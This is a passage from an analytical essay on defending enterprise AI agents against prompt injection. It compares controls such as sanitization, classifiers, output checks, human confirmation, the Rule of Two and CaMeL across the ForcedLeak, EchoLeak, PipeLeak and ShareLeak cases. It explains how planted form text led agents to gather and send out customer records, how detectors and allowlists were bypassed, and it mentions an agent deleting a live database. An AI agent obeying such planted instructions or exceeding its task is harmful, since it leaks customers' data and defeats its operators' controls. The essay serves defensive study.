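At a company using Agentforce, a good inventory would have shown that one agent read entries from a public form and could also query the customer database. Someone might have noticed the combination and reduced the agent's permissions. After Noma published the attack, the company could also have used the inventory to find which agents to check. But somebody has to act on what the inventory shows. NHI Mgmt Group, which covers the security of machine accounts, calls AI bills of materials "governance artefacts,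 not security controls".

ForcedLeak exploited an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted domains. A customer's inventory of agents would not have included that domain. Salesforce needed to track its domains and their renewal dates, which is a routine task for any company with a website.

### Sanitization

Sanitizing input means removing or neutralizing its dangerous parts before a program uses it. Websites do this to stop visitors' text from running as code. An ordinary sanitizer would have stripped the HTML image tag from the Description field, including the address of Noma's server. The agent would still have read a request for a preview image, but would have had no address to load it from.

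An attacker could get around HTML sanitization by describing the image in words and letting the agent write the tag. The other planted requests contained no markup and read as ordinary questions. A program can find and remove HTML because it has a fixed syntax, but a harmful question in English can use the same words as a harmless one.

A shorter Description field would have helped only a little, because an attacker could have shortened the text to fit, for example by cutting the colour question, which the theft didn't need.

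### Three kinds of guardrail

A runtime guardrail inspects or blocks an agent's inputs, tool calls or outputs as it runs. Noma recommends guardrails on all three and says that they "would have prevented ForcedLeak time-delayed execution". This is a prediction, because Noma doesn't report repeating the attack with any of them switched on. It is more plausible for some guardrails than for others.

Injection detection looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, usually with a second model that classifies text. A detector could have flagged Noma's text, because customers don't normally submit HTML with a gap for the answer to an earlier question. But Aim Labs got EchoLeak past Microsoft's classifier with ordinary wording. Detectors can also be too narrow. In 2025 Zenity stole customer data from a test agent it had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents. Zenity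 later wrote in an article on the Cloud Security Alliance website that, judging from its own tests, Microsoft's fix was mainly a classifier that blocked the specific text Zenity had used.

Limits on tool calls look more promising. A rule in ordinary code could have restricted an agent working on one lead to that lead's record. Even if the agent had then obeyed every planted instruction, it would have had no other email addresses to send. A rule that only checked whether the agent was allowed to query the database would have let the request through. But the stricter rule would also prevent an employee from using the agent to compare a new lead with existing customers. Noma's advice to isolate agents that process outside data is similar, and it may be the most useful item on the list, although Noma gives it only half a sentence.

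Output checks examine the reply before the page displays it. A check that used Salesforce's list of trusted domains would have approved Noma's image, because the expired domain was on the list. Removing all images, or looking for email addresses inside URLs, would have caught it.

Even with a correct list, the check can have bugs. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that Zenity's SalesBleed attack got past Trusted URLs because the check mishandled some domain endings and special characters. Agentforce could then display a message that security policy had blocked the content, even though the data had already left.

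### Is stopping 95 per cent of attacks enough?

Willison distrusts injection detectors in general. In the 2025 post on the lethal trifecta, Willison complained that vendors advertise products that catch 95 per cent of attacks, and called that a failing grade in web security. A spam filter that misses one message in 20 is still useful because the missed message does little harm, but an attacker who wants a customer database can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

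Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64 per cent of the time. By the fourteenth attempt, the attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded. If the filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, at least one of 20 would still succeed about 18 per cent of the time.

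Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the figure. If an attacker submits the same text 20 times and the filter always reaches the same verdict, the chance stays at 5 per cent. But an attacker who can see what fails will change the text, and may get through much sooner than independent attempts would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, found that attackers who adapted to a defence could usually defeat it. Once a text works, the attacker can use it on every other company with the same filter.

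Web-to-Lead makes repeated attempts easy because anyone can submit more leads. Antipov points out that even a single planted lead gives the attacker another chance every time an employee asks about it.

The best argument for filters is that they can be combined. If an output check stops 95 per cent of the attacks that get past the first filter, only 0.25 per cent of attempts succeed, and 20 independent attempts succeed at least once about 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI also advises companies that deploy agents to combine measures, by assuming that whatever an agent reads is untrusted, limiting the agent's authority to the task, and enforcing the limits before harm occurs. But the calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and a skilled attacker designs one attack to beat all of them, as with EchoLeak, which got past three layers with a single email.

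Willison advises removing one part of the trifecta, usually the agent's ability to send data out. That makes sense for a sales agent, which is of little use without customer data and has to read what customers write. But an agent can have several ways to send data out, and closing one leaves the others open.

### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, published two attacks that showed this. By then, Salesforce had been enforcing Trusted URLs for seven months. In PipeLeak, one of the two, Capsule attacked Agentforce through a public lead form, as ForcedLeak had, and sent the data out by email, which Trusted URLs did not cover.

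CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how the attacker puts instructions in the form and an employee later asks the agent to review the lead. The agent treats the instructions as part of its task, retrieves customer records with a function called GetLeadsInformation, and emails them to the attacker. Capsule showed that the agent would send many leads' records. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, said the tests never reached a limit and the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM", according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). The employee saw no sign that records had been sent.

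ShareLeak worked much the same way on Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker filled in a comment field on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists within a company. The comment imitated a system message, which developers use to give a model its standing instructions. Copilot Studio joined the comment to the agent's real instructions without sanitizing it. The agent then collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emailed them out through Outlook.

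ShareLeak shows that detecting an attack does not always stop it. Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. Neither CSO Online nor VentureBeat explains whether the system was set only to report such requests or whether the flag came too late. Microsoft's data loss prevention, which is meant to stop confidential material from leaving a company, did not react because the agent used a permitted Outlook action.

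The two companies responded differently. Capsule found ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft also gave it a CVE with a severity of 7.5, which MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records. When Capsule published, PipeLeak had neither a CVE nor a public advisory.

### Asking a person first

Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the route for sending the data out "configuration-specific". Customers could already choose to make a person approve the agent's actions. Capsule's Paz objected to this, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce has patched PipeLeak, but VentureBeat, citing Capsule, wrote that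 the email route was still open.

Capsule had a good case against Salesforce's reply, because many customers keep the default settings. Its case against confirmation itself is weaker. Paz was talking about approving every operation, but a company can require approval only for particular ones, such as emails to outsiders. An employee who asked for a review of one lead has a good chance of noticing that the email they are asked to approve would send other customers' details to a stranger. But someone who approves dozens of routine messages a day may stop reading them and miss it.

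Asking the user for confirmation would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because it sent the data out through an image. Confirmation can also come too late. Antipov mentions a flaw in the coding tool Kiro that could send data to an attacker before the user pressed the button to allow it.

Confirmation is still worth having for actions that people can see and judge. In another part of SalesBleed, Zenity's planted lead made Agentforce post phishing messages in a company's Slack discussions without approval. There was no clear sign of who had started the messages. Salesforce now requires confirmation for risky Slack actions by default.

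The table compares the main controls. The entries for detection and output checks against EchoLeak, and for output checks against PipeLeak, come from the attacks themselves. The other entries are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Control | ForcedLeak | EchoLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | Shows the exposure but blocks nothing | Shows the exposure but blocks nothing | Shows the exposure but blocks nothing |
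| Removing markup from input | Stops Noma's text but not a reworded version | An attacker could reword the email | Little use, since the data leaves by email |
| Injection detection | Might notice the image request | Microsoft's classifier missed it | Might notice the instruction to send records |
| Limiting queries to one lead | Stops the theft of other leads' data | Does not apply, since Copilot searches many sources | Stops the theft of other leads' data |
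| Checking web addresses in output | Fails while the expired domain is on the list | Microsoft's filter missed one link format | Does not cover email |
| Human confirmation | No action to confirm | No action to confirm | Gives the employee a chance to refuse |

### Could traditional controls have worked?

Noma wrote that mixing users' instructions with outside data creates a confusion "that traditional security controls cannot address". This is largely true of the confusion itself, since no firewall or permission setting can make a model separate instructions from data. But it is misleading about the theft, because a Content Security Policy is a standard web defence. Salesforce could have blocked the route Noma used to send data out by renewing the expired domain or removing it from the policy's list of allowed domains. Limiting an account's access to the records it needs is another traditional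 control, and it would have reduced the damage in both ForcedLeak and PipeLeak.

Noma's claim works better as a warning against relying on an allowlist alone. A well-maintained list still fails if a trusted service accepts data from anyone. Willison (2026) describes two examples. In one, PromptArmor attacked an Anthropic agent that was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers. The planted text included the attacker's access key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. In the other, Superhuman's email assistant submitted the contents of dozens of private emails to the attacker's Google Form.

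Companies also keep finding ways for data to leak that they had missed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) covers a since-patched flaw in ChatGPT's HTML previews that let data out despite Lockdown Mode. In December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* reported three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email without a click, more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

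### What the researchers sell

Noma, Aim and Capsule all sell defences of the kind they recommend. Noma's report on ForcedLeak ends by inviting readers to contact the company for help. Noma's chief executive, Niv Braun, argues in TechNadu's *AI Observability* that defenders must watch every prompt, response and tool call in real time, a service Noma provides. Capsule announced $7 million in funding on the day it published PipeLeak and ShareLeak.

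Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but still calls Zenity's work on Copilot Studio "sobering". That attitude is reasonable for ForcedLeak too. Salesforce could check the attack and had reason to dispute it if it didn't work, but nobody had the same opportunity or motive to check Noma's statement that its recommended controls would have prevented it.

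Vendors' views on what a guardrail should watch also match their products. Capsule uses small language models to judge each tool call before it runs, and Paz calls intent "the new perimeter". Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that analysing intent "cannot always work", and prefers to track what an agent does, as CrowdStrike's product does. Zaitsev is right that a model judging another model's intentions will make mistakes. But tracking actions would not have been enough to stop ForcedLeak either, unless someone had first decided that an agent answering one lead should not collect every lead's email address.

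### Designing the agent differently

Other defences limit what the agent can do, so safety depends less on spotting an attack. In October 2025 Meta published its Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta but also covers an attacker who alters records without stealing any.

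The agent in ForcedLeak had all three properties. Under the rule, a company could have let the agent answer leads without seeing other customers' records, or let it search the whole database but kept it away from text written by strangers. Either way, the company would have lost part of what it wanted the agent to do.

According to daily.dev's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing*, Noma's report *Lethal by Design* criticises the rule for failing to prevent agents from destroying things on their own, and gives the example of an agent made by the software company Replit that wiped out a live database. An agent could follow the rule and still do this, because it doesn't need to read anything from an attacker. The criticism is fair, but the rule was meant for prompt injection, and Noma is promoting a framework of its own.

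CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text and can return information from it, but can't use tools. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against rules about where that data may go.

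With CaMeL, the first model would have written a program for the employee's task without seeing Alice Bob's text. The task did not require fetching every lead's email address, and the planted questions could not have added that step to the program. In a standard set of agent tests, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, while a system without the defence completed 84 per cent. CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its rules.

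The loss would probably be greater for a request like the one in ForcedLeak. The employee asked the agent to answer a lead's questions, and under CaMeL the model that plans the lookups can't read those questions. If a genuine customer asked something the program didn't cover, the agent would have to leave it unanswered or ask the employee.
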